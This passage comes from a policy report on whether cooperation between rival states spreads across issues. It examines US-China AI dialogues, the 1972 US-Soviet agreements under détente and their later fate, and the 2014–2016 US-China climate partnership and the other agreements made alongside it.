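The same president or party leader decides on both AI and nuclear weapons, so trust that two leaders build on one subject can carry over to others without going through their ministries. Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) argues that personal bonds formed face to face can help leaders read each other's signals more accurately. The main successful example is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who met in Geneva in 1985 and two years later signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

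Wheeler also studies the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, who met warmly in Lahore in February 1999. By May, Indian troops were fighting Pakistani forces that had crossed the line dividing Kashmir. Trust between the leaders did not restrain Pakistan's army, and such trust tends to end when one leader leaves office. Trump and Xi discuss AI alongside trade and Taiwan, so any trust between them would be hard to attribute to their talks about AI.

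### Ideas that pass between experts

Experts can influence a rival government by changing its view of its own interests, even if it becomes no more trusting. Emanuel Adler traced an example in a 1992 article on the origins of nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American scientists and strategists developed the idea that enemies share an interest in stable deterrence, and that missile defences could undermine it by making a first strike more attractive. Some of them took the idea into the Kennedy administration, and Soviet specialists picked it up partly through scientific meetings. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued that missile defences were a way to save lives, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them.

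Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an expensive race in missile defences that the United States might win, so ideas were probably only part of the cause. The ideas spread between countries but within a single subject. An idea from AI talks would spread to another subject only if it were useful there, as rules for reporting accidents might be, and if the experts who held it had access to the officials in charge of that subject.

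### What unofficial AI dialogues have achieved

The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy are among the older unofficial dialogues on AI. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds since October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, funded meetings in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

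Some participants have also worked on nuclear matters, mostly in general security jobs. The South China Morning Post reported that the first leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired general who had commanded US forces in Afghanistan. Colin Kahl, who opened a public session (Brookings, 2025), had been US under secretary of defense for policy, a post that includes nuclear policy. Biological risk is also on the agenda, and Edelman says Chinese counterparts are among those who have raised it. But this concern is mainly about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, so it has little to do with most pandemic cooperation.

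The talks have produced three reports on AI terminology, and members of both delegations wrote Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. An official text that borrowed a definition from the reports would be good evidence of influence. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed using unofficial talks to decide which non-nuclear strategic weapons a rule on human control should also cover. If governments acted on this, it would be a fairly clear case of experts carrying an idea from AI into arms control.

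The evidence that unofficial talks have influenced governments is mostly timing and claims by people close to the talks. An article in China-US Focus credits unofficial dialogues with laying "an important foundation" for the official talks, which began in May 2024, more than four years after the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Yet Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls the first official meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Careful preparation by experts should have prevented that mismatch if officials had been listening. Edelman argues more modestly that unofficial talks let experts explore ideas that governments can later adopt or disown.

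The talks also depend on the relationship they are supposed to improve. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the talks progressed haltingly between 2019 and 2024 because of growing strategic differences. Chan thinks an official dialogue matters partly because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. If so, official talks may help unofficial ones as much as the reverse.

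The International Dialogues on AI Safety have a different membership. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The best-known signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are computer scientists. The Beijing statement proposed banning AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that would help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces, added incident reporting and suggested making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Bengio also chairs the international scientific report on AI safety, which covers biological misuse, so the dialogues are linked to official work on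 AI, but not to the officials who negotiate over warheads or share virus samples.

In another unofficial dialogue, influence may have run the other way. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the eighth round of talks on the digital economy, including AI, held in Beijing that October. The Chinese co-host was the China-U.S. Green Fund, which invests in environmental projects, so ties formed through green investment may have helped talks on AI.

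## Did arms control, health and environmental agreements strengthen one another during détente?

Détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1969 to 1979, is probably the best historical test of whether agreements between rivals reinforce one another. In one week of May 1972, the two governments signed agreements on nuclear missiles and naval safety, and four others on pollution, medicine, space and science. Nixon told Congress afterwards that these four would form "habits of cooperation" and give both countries a growing stake in good relations, in a speech quoted by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

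Arms control, health and environmental agreements mostly did not strengthen one another during détente. American presidents cut back the scientific agreements to punish Soviet conduct elsewhere, and there is little sign that joint work on cancer or pollution made nuclear agreements easier. But a few technical contacts outlasted détente, and one probably helped American scientists set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site in 1986.

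### One week in Moscow

Nixon arrived in Moscow on 22 May 1972, and the signings began the next day.

| Date | Agreement | How the work began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 May | Environmental protection | Officials negotiated the text in Moscow on 4–6 May 1972 |
| 23 May | Medical science and public health | The two health ministers set up a joint committee by letter in February 1972 |
| 24 May | Space | The head of NASA began an approach to Soviet scientists in October 1969 |
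| 24 May | Science and technology | US agencies started exploring joint projects in 1970 |
| 25 May | Incidents at sea | Washington proposed talks in 1968 |
| 26 May | ABM Treaty and SALT I interim agreement | Formal arms talks opened in November 1969 |
| 29 May | Basic Principles, a statement on how the two states should behave | Kissinger discussed a draft in Moscow in April 1972 |

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements. The ABM Treaty allowed each side only two sites for defence against ballistic missiles, and the interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

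The White House handled the major political subjects itself. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger writes that a private channel with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, led to the agreed approach to SALT, an agreement on access to Berlin and the summit. When Nixon announced the summit in October 1971, Kissinger told colleagues that the leaders would expect to have an arms agreement by the time they met, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIV*.

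Specialists negotiated nearly everything else. When the navies discussed how close their ships and aircraft could come to each other, the Soviet side wanted exact distances and the Americans wanted general language about prudence. The final text contained no distances. American and Soviet engineers had agreed on how to manage a joint space flight by 6 April. According to NASA, this allowed the leaders to put the flight on the summit agenda. The environment agreement came much later. A record in the CIA's files shows Gordon MacDonald, an American environmental official, negotiating its text in Moscow less than three weeks before Nixon signed it.

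In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written shortly before the trip, Kissinger listed seven of these lesser agreements and told Nixon that only the commercial one was likely to deserve much of the leaders' time. In his memoirs, he calls such agreements "not politically significant" and says that most of the signings waited for the summit because the departments wanted recognition for having done the negotiating and Nixon wanted a share of the glory. But he also says that the White House used the approaching summit to prod both bureaucracies into finishing their work. The summit's date therefore helped get agreements finished, as deadlines fairly often do in diplomacy, but there is no sign that officials finished the health agreement because the missile talks were going well.

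The package survived a serious dispute over Vietnam before it was signed. North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, launched an offensive on 30 March 1972, and American bombers hit four Soviet merchant ships while striking back, as the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) describes. On 8 May Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong, the port through which Soviet supplies reached North Vietnam. Soviet leaders protested but went ahead with the summit. They wanted the arms agreements and trade, Nixon had just visited Beijing, and the West German parliament was about to vote on treaties accepting the post-war borders in Europe.

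### How linkage turned on its authors

Nixon and Kissinger came to office in 1969 intending to tie progress on subjects Moscow cared about, such as arms control and trade, to Soviet restraint in Vietnam and the Middle East. According to the State Department, Soviet leaders had similarly held up President Lyndon Johnson's proposed arms talks in the late 1960s by tying them to settlements in the same two regions.

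The results for Nixon were mixed. Moscow put the summit ahead of solidarity with North Vietnam, but it did not stop the war or end its arms shipments. It also kept backing its allies in the Middle East in 1973 and in Angola in 1975. Kissinger could never very credibly threaten to withhold arms control, because the United States also wanted a limit on Soviet missiles.

Trade seemed to offer more leverage, because the Soviet Union needed American grain, machinery and credit more than Americans needed Soviet goods. In a trade agreement signed in October 1972, the Soviet Union promised to repay part of its wartime debts, and the United States promised to charge Soviet goods the ordinary tariffs that most countries paid. Nixon also allowed loans from the government's Export-Import Bank, which helped finance the sale of a $342 million truck plant.

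But only Congress could lower the tariffs. That August the Soviet government had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews leaving for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to deny ordinary tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The threat seems to have worked for a while. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and nearly 35,000 Jews left that year.

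Jackson then pressed for public assurances of even higher emigration, while Congress set a low limit on Export-Import Bank loans to the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford signed the amendment into law in January 1975. Moscow renounced the trade agreement within two weeks, and only about 13,000 Jews emigrated that year. Soviet leaders had been willing to quietly allow more emigration in return for substantial trade and credit, but they would not accept a public condition on their domestic policy once the benefits had shrunk.

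Kissinger had wanted to choose the conditions for trade himself. But once the White House had presented trade as a reward for good behaviour, it had no principled reason to object when Senator Jackson wanted to reward a different kind of good behaviour. In theories of linkage, a third issue like Jackson's condition can destroy a package that two governments would otherwise accept. The condition also left Kissinger with much less to offer in later crises.

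The other agreements survived the collapse of the trade agreement. An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit six months later, scientists continued to visit each other, and the arms talks went on. No clause tied these agreements to the tariff, so neither government had to give them up.

### What the smaller agreements produced

The early results were modest. By November 1973 the environment programme had 17 working groups and 109 topics, and had cost the United States about $500,000. In January 1975 the GAO reviewed it together with the space and science agreements and found that the exchange of information had been limited and of little technical benefit to the United States, although the meetings had established rapport. Two working groups could not agree which of them should study polar bears. In water resources, no information was exchanged in the 13 months after the first work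 plan.

Suspicion persisted despite the friendly meetings. The US government refused to let Soviet engineers visit the Grand Coulee Dam because Moscow had three times refused Americans access to a comparable Soviet dam. The engineers then turned to an American company that had equipment installed at Grand Coulee, and the company arranged a two-day tour.

The space flight went much better. American and Soviet engineers had one clearly defined task that neither side could complete alone, regular telephone calls, and ample funding, with NASA's share put at $250 million. The Soviet government disclosed details of an earlier accident that had killed three cosmonauts. But the flight led to nothing further in space for years, because the two governments had not agreed on another joint crewed flight.

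There is some evidence that the science and environment agreements drew money away from other work. Congress had set aside no money for them, so project leaders paid for travel and interpreters out of their existing budgets, and several worried that their other work would suffer. However, the sums were small and mostly affected research in the same fields.

Scientists disagreed about how much difference the agreements made. The Congressional Research Service (1977) collected letters about one of the later agreements, a 1973 agreement on ocean studies. One correspondent, from the University of Washington, thought that détente made such agreements inevitable and that scientists would have found ways to cooperate without one, but that the agreement did make some of the work easier.

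### Afghanistan, Poland and a Korean airliner

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the successor to the 1972 missile agreement, and the US government cut its support for scientific exchanges. In 1982 the Reagan administration let three agreements lapse to punish Moscow for martial law in Poland. It dropped talks on renewing a fourth after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983.

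A White House file from about 1984, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, shows how unevenly the cuts fell.

| Agreement | US participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | Position by early 1984 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed |
| Health and artificial heart | 54% | In force |
| Transport | 50% | Renewal suspended |
| Environment | 45% | In force |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force, nearly inactive |
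| Science and technology | 11% | Lapsed in 1982 |
| World oceans | 5% | In force |
| Energy | 0% | Lapsed in 1982 |

The space agreement also lapsed in 1982. Timing partly explains which agreements survived. The administration decided to extend the environment agreement in November 1981, a month before Poland declared martial law, whereas the space, energy and science agreements came up for renewal a few months after the declaration. The subject of the agreements mattered too. The energy agreement expired on 28 June 1982, while Washington extended the agreement on artificial hearts, signed at the same 1974 summit, to 28 June 1987.

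Usefulness to the United States does not fully explain the choice either. According to the same White House file, the space agreement had clearly favoured the American side. After Afghanistan, officials were told to pursue only energy work with "low visibility and substantial benefit". Space cooperation offered the benefit but was highly visible. The publicity that made joint space flight attractive at a summit also made cancelling it an effective rebuke. Cancelling research on heart disease would have been a much weaker gesture.

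Even the agreements that survived were scaled back. American spending on the environment programme fell from $277,000 in the 1981 fiscal year to $195,500 the next, and the number of Soviet visitors fell from 69 to 37. Neither Carter nor Reagan would let the programme's joint committee meet after the invasion, although the agreement, as printed in the EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty*, normally required a meeting every year. In energy research, an American superconducting magnet that had cost $4 million was used seven times in a Soviet test plant and never again. Carey's *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of a 1986 study of the science agreement, reports that a few of the agreement's 11 working groups achieved respectable results before it suddenly ended, while several others had little to show.

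Exchanges of flu viruses continued, although American spending on the influenza work fell from $40,900 in the 1981 fiscal year to $31,100 the next. Scientists meeting in Soviet Kazakhstan in November 1980 wrote guidelines for checking unusual virus reports, so that laboratory errors would not alarm health authorities. In 1982 Soviet laboratories found odd strains of the H1N1 virus and the two sides exchanged samples. Each country could lose a good deal by learning about a new strain late, and few people outside the laboratories paid attention to the exchanges.

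The agreement on incidents at sea survived best. Yearly incidents fell from 100 to 40 within two years of its signing, according to Pedrozo (2012), and in 1973 the navies extended it to cover merchant ships. Its hardest test came in spring 1980, when the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around an American vessel in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review existed to deal with violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim a breach of the agreement.

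The review went ahead in Moscow two weeks later, without the usual lavish entertainment. The Soviet delegates kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Unlike the environment committee, the naval talks served a purpose that became more urgent as relations worsened, and officers who knew the subject ran them. The talks were still cordial in 1983, but they did not rescue SALT II or stop the Soviet delegation from walking out of negotiations on medium-range missiles that November.

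In one odd case, know-how from a cooperative civilian programme did carry over to the arms race. According to the Reagan file, an American who had worked with Soviet specialists on polymer concrete used what he had learned to win a contract for building MX missile bases.

By 1984 Reagan wanted better relations with Moscow. The White House file includes proposals for a visit by the health secretary and new meetings on the environment, intended partly to show the Soviets and the American public that he was serious about dialogue. That June he announced that his government was reviving the environment, housing, health and agriculture agreements. Arms talks resumed in March 1985. The Scientist's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* later reported that Washington had also revived the space agreement.

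### Smallpox and acid rain

Soviet and American cooperation against smallpox began before détente. Supporters of scientific diplomacy often cite this cooperation, which helped to eradicate the disease in the 1970s. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to the WHO's members in 1958. The WHO intensified the campaign in 1967, during the Vietnam War, under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for much of the work in West and Central Africa.

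The campaign to eradicate smallpox started well before détente and finished just as détente was ending. Experts certified the eradication in December 1979, about two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The American and Soviet governments both wanted the disease gone, and they could work on this through the WHO without signing an agreement with each other. Détente may have made some of the work more pleasant, but it cannot have caused the cooperation, which had already begun.

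Cooperation on health also did not bring Soviet restraint with germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before the summit. It then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which worked on smallpox among other diseases, while Soviet doctors were distributing vaccine and swapping flu strains with Americans. The doctors were probably sincere, but they did not control the weapons programme, and American officials would have been badly wrong to treat the doctors' good conduct as evidence of restraint.

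The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is a much better example of cooperation in one area carrying over to another. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, accepted Europe's borders and made commitments on human rights. The Act also covered economic and environmental cooperation and mentioned air pollution that crosses borders. Later that year the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed Europe-wide conferences on the environment, energy and transport. Norway and Sweden, where acid rain was damaging lakes, used his proposal to press for a treaty.

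More than 30 states signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979. Its preamble refers to the Helsinki Final Act, and negotiators worked through the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which the Final Act had named as a suitable forum. Good relations were evidently not enough to produce such an agreement, since the United States and Canada, close allies with an acid rain dispute of their own, did not reach a bilateral one until 1991. In Europe, the Soviet Union wanted to keep détente going, preferably on a subject less awkward than human rights, and this gave the Nordic countries a chance to press for an agreement.

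Even so, the governments at Helsinki had planned this carry-over by putting security and the environment in one document, so the environmental talks did not depend on trust spreading from one group of officials to another. The convention also owed little to the 1972 US–Soviet environment agreement, since its main sponsors were Nordic and its main forum was European.

### Decoration or investment?

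Many others have shared Kissinger's low opinion of the smaller agreements. *Puppet as Prince*, a magazine article preserved by the CIA, granted that the ocean and space agreements mattered in themselves but called them "hardly the stuff of summits", adding that they gave the conference more weight. The historian Stephen Brain argued in 2016 that Soviet leaders took up environmental diplomacy in the 1970s largely for the prestige of appearing green.

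People who ran the exchanges tend to rate them more highly. Waxmonsky (1988), in *U.S.-USSR Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, counted about 2,200 specialists who had travelled under the environment programme in eight years, and expected its work on the ozone layer to help the talks that soon led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Waxmonsky managed the American side of the programme, so was not a neutral judge, but the expectation is plausible because scientists were discussing the same chemicals that diplomats wanted to restrict. Yale Richmond, a retired American diplomat, argued more broadly in *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War* (2003) that exchanges exposed influential Soviet citizens to new ideas. One of his main examples is Alexander Yakovlev, later a close adviser to Gorbachev. But Yakovlev studied in New York in 1958, under an earlier exchange agreement, so his case is weak evidence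 of the value of the agreements Nixon signed.

The best evidence for a delayed benefit comes from joint earthquake research. Under the environment agreement, American and Soviet seismologists ran instruments together in Tajikistan, including around Garm. Seismometers also detect underground nuclear explosions, and disputes over how to check for secret tests had obstructed a complete test ban since the 1950s. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the two countries' main test sites. By July American scientists were recording near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, the first time a Soviet government had allowed this.

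Igor Nersesov, a Soviet seismologist who had worked with Americans at Garm under the earlier programme, also took part in the monitoring project, and his institute was involved in both. But the main link between the two sides was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, who had got to know American arms control scientists through separate meetings in the early 1980s. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and wanted to show that a ban could be verified. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives such networks of scientists real credit for changes in Soviet arms policy, but stresses that they needed access to a leader who would listen. The work at Garm probably made the project quicker and easier to staff, but the project would very likely not have happened without Gorbachev.

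### What the three tests show

The timing gives little reason to think that arms control produced the other agreements of 1972. Work on naval safety and space began before the formal missile talks or at about the same time, and American and Soviet doctors had been visiting each other since a polio outbreak in 1956. The environment agreement came late enough for progress in the missile talks to have influenced it, but the approaching summit explains its timing at least as well.

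There was also little overlap among the negotiators. Naval officers, NASA engineers and health officials each negotiated their own agreements, and Kissinger, who was involved in nearly everything, thought most of these agreements unimportant. Work on one subject carried over to another only when the two were closely related, as when the naval rules were extended to merchant ships or earthquake research helped detect explosions.

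Warmer relations seem to be enough to produce scientific cooperation, even without arms control. France and the Soviet Union signed agreements on space and science when President de Gaulle visited Moscow in June 1966. Their relations were warming, but they had no arms control agreement with each other and were not negotiating one. The United States and China also had no arms treaty when they signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, within weeks of opening full diplomatic relations. Cooperation could also continue while arms control was failing, as when American and Soviet laboratories kept sharing flu viruses in the early 1980s.

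A common cause therefore explains most of what happened during détente, though cooperation on one subject carried over modestly to closely related ones. The evidence that disputes in one area harmed cooperation in others is considerably stronger than the evidence that trust in one area helped others. American officials cited the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, martial law in Poland and the shooting down of a Korean airliner when they cut the scientific agreements, but no one has identified a Soviet or American official who made concessions on missiles because joint cancer research was going well.

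## Did the US–China climate partnership of 2014–2016 lead to cooperation on anything else?

In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced how far each country would limit its greenhouse gas emissions. Over the next two years, their governments also reached agreements on military safety, hacking, Ebola and nuclear security. The climate partnership is probably the closest precedent for the current AI talks, because it involved the same two countries and a danger to the whole world, and American officials hoped from the start that it would help the rest of the relationship.

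The climate partnership led to more climate agreements. It probably did little for talks on the other subjects, most of which had started earlier and had their own negotiators.

### Nine months of secret talks

American and Chinese experts were discussing climate change unofficially before Obama took office. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American think tank that helped run the meetings, reported that they had been going on for more than a year when Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, visited Washington in March 2009. Xie first met Todd Stern, Obama's climate envoy, on that visit. In a Georgetown University interview, *Todd Stern* (2019), Stern recalls telling Xie that climate could become a "positive pillar" of a US–China relationship full of disputes. The two became friends, took each other to their home towns and went to a baseball game.

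Their first notable success came in June 2013, when Obama and Xi met at the Sunnylands estate in California. The presidents agreed to work on limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), potent greenhouse gases used in air conditioners. In January 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what to do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two countries announce their emissions targets together, a year before the UN climate conference in Paris. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, which usually negotiated alongside other developing countries, would want to be seen siding with the United States.

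Stern sounded out Xie in February, and Kerry raised the idea with Xi a few days later. According to *How a deal was sealed*, by the journalist Jeff Goodell, Chinese leaders were interested but not eager. Obama wrote to Xi in March about several subjects, including climate, North Korea and the South China Sea, and sent a second letter in September that emphasised the climate announcement. That month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli told Obama that Xi agreed and wanted to make the announcement around the Asia-Pacific summit in Beijing in November.

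Chinese officials proposed numerical targets only in the last week of October, when they offered to stop the growth of China's carbon dioxide emissions by around 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Communist Party's Standing Committee had already approved 2030. The Americans offered to cut US emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. In the final bargaining, China agreed to publish its goal of getting about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, and the Americans accepted language that kept a distinction between rich and developing countries. The negotiators finished without any leaks the day before the summit began.

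The two presidents managed this without much trust. Orville Schell, a China specialist whom Goodell interviewed, saw "no warmth between them". But both had domestic reasons to act. Chinese city dwellers were angry about smog, much of it from coal, and Obama was already planning limits on emissions from American power plants. Those limits, which the administration proposed in June 2014, also worked somewhat like the costly signals in Kydd's model, because a government that did not mean to cut emissions would have had little reason to start a fight with Congress over limits.

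The climate talks also continued through two serious quarrels. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. In August a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol aircraft. Secrecy may have helped the talks continue, because cancelling talks that the public didn't know about would have been a poor way to show anger.

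### From Beijing to Paris and Kigali

In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), Obama and Xi committed to working towards an agreement in Paris the following year. Their negotiators also agreed on wording to address an old dispute over how to divide obligations between countries. Earlier climate treaties had put most obligations on a fixed list of rich countries. The 2014 text kept the principle that countries have different responsibilities but added "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed a country's duties to grow as it became richer. The Paris Agreement contains the same phrase.

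By the overlap test, this link is about as clear as one could hope for. The same people were involved too. Stern and Xie led their delegations in Paris, and Climate Home News reports that many credit their relationship with delivering the treaty. Even so, Stern recalls that he was still negotiating hard with the Chinese side two days before the talks ended.

On 3 September 2016 Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris Agreement together. It could take effect only when at least 55 parties, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. The United States and China accounted for about 38% of emissions in the official count. The agreement took effect on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. No party could leave within four years of that date, so the United States remained a member until November 2020, although Trump had announced its withdrawal in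 June 2017.

According to the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), the two governments also promised in September 2016 to seek an HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Nearly 200 parties adopted one the next month in Kigali, Rwanda. Cooperation on climate thus extended to an ozone treaty, but the two subjects were closely related, because HFCs matter mainly for their effect on the climate.

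Some of this progress would have come anyway, because solar power was getting cheaper and Chinese leaders wanted cleaner air. The 2009 Copenhagen conference is a rough comparison. The United States and China had no joint position there, and leaders reached only a political accord, which the full conference did not adopt. Much else changed between 2009 and 2015, but Paris probably would not have succeeded if the two largest emitters had still disagreed.

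### What else the two governments agreed

The agreements on other subjects all had roots that predate the climate announcement.

| Agreement | Where it began | Who handled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two military memoranda, November 2014 | A discussion between Obama and Xi in June 2013 | The defence ministries |
| Joint work on Ebola, 2014–15 | The West African outbreak of 2014 | Health officials, with the White House coordinating on the US side |
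| Pledge on commercial hacking, September 2015 | Obama's complaints to Xi in June 2013 | The White House and a senior Chinese security official |
| Nuclear security statement, March 2016 | Projects dating from the first nuclear security summit, in 2010 | Energy, atomic energy and foreign ministry officials |

The climate deal could still have sped these up, so each needs a closer look.

One military memorandum set out rules for encounters between warships, and the other set up a voluntary system for announcing major military activities. Neither was binding, according to Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* (2014). The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to the presidents' 2013 discussion of safety at sea and in the air. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*,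 the August encounter with the patrol aircraft made the US government keener to get results before the November summit. The military and climate negotiations therefore had the same deadline, but there is no sign that they were otherwise connected.

China contributed about $130 million to the international Ebola response and worked with the United States on supplies and treatment facilities in Liberia, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014). *Six Crises* (Rice, 2020) describes Americans and Chinese working side by side at a Chinese laboratory in Sierra Leone. China had sent the laboratory's staff there in September 2014, while the climate talks were still secret, so the health workers are very unlikely to have been following the climate negotiators' example.

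Rice, Obama's national security adviser, led the American side of this cooperation, so the White House is the most likely link between Ebola and climate cooperation. Pacific Forum reports that when the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited that autumn, the White House listed climate change and Ebola together as "shared challenges". Both governments seem to have wanted a list of things they could do together before the Beijing summit. China also had its own reasons to fight Ebola, including keeping the disease out and winning goodwill in Africa.

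The hacking pledge owed most to the threat of sanctions. In the summer of 2015, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing to impose them over the theft of American trade secrets. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. The presidents also had a climate statement to issue during that visit, the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), which called climate "a new pillar" of the relationship. Wanting to protect their work on climate may have given both sides a little more reason to settle. But China later made similar promises on hacking to Britain, Canada and Australia, with which it had no comparable climate partnership.

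Nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, is the area where the climate partnership is most likely to have led to further cooperation. In March 2016 the two governments announced annual talks on the subject, the first of which had taken place in Stockholm that February, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2016). They also agreed to help convert small Chinese-built reactors in Ghana and Nigeria so that they no longer needed weapons-grade uranium. One link between the two subjects is Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, who joined the climate talks in Beijing in July 2014 and returned in March 2016 to open a nuclear security training centre, according to Nuclear Security Summit 2016's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear*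 (2016).

The link between the climate partnership and the centre is weaker than it looks. Moniz, a nuclear physicist, would have opened the centre anyway, because his department was responsible for nuclear materials as well as energy. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, traces the project to the first nuclear security summit, more than four years before the climate announcement.

The climate partnership may have had slightly more influence on the form of the 2016 nuclear security statement. *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) reports that the two governments had stopped issuing general joint statements at state visits after 2011. In September 2015 the presidents issued a joint statement only on climate, and six months later they issued one on nuclear security.

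Events from 2017 on provide a rough version of the absence test. The new Trump administration abandoned the climate partnership, but in August 2017 the two countries' top generals signed an agreement on regular communication. Engineers converted the Ghanaian reactor that year and the Nigerian one in 2018. Military communication and reactor conversion evidently did not need the climate channel. Health cooperation did shrink, and by early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14. But the same administration ended the climate partnership and cut the health staff, so the first decision need not have caused the second.

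### Did the hacking stop?

In 2015, the US and Chinese governments pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that steals business secrets to help their companies. The pledge still allowed spying for national security. It is the only agreement of the period for which outsiders have published regular measurements.

The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in China's interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures from the same data, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

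The decline began more than a year before the pledge. FireEye's analysts attribute it to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. But the monthly figure fell faster after July 2015, by about 3.5 a month compared with about two a month before. Some of that faster fall came just before Xi's visit, when sanctions looked likely, so the threat of sanctions may have mattered as much as the pledge. The data also come from FireEye's own customers and systems, and the figure would fall if hackers became better at avoiding detection.

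The improvement did not last. Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement* reports that Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China was violating the agreement, though he added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. That April, CNAS (2018), an American think tank, had found fairly limited evidence of obvious breaches, partly because the terms were so vague. For example, a hacker who steals aircraft designs may be serving an army, a company or both.

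Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may have never intended to stop, and used the quiet period to move the work from easily detected military units to more skilled spies. Or it may have seen little point in keeping its promise once Trump imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. If the second explanation is right, the same downturn in relations damaged both the hacking pledge and the climate partnership, and neither caused the other to fail.

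### What did not move

The climate partnership survived the dispute over the South China Sea but did not visibly ease it. Obama's March 2014 letter raised both issues, but only the climate request produced results. China spent the next two years building artificial islands on disputed reefs, with much of the work in the Spratly Islands. In September 2015 Xi surprised American officials by saying that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratlys, but by 2018 China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles there. China also rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in July 2016, less than eight weeks before the two presidents joined the Paris Agreement together.

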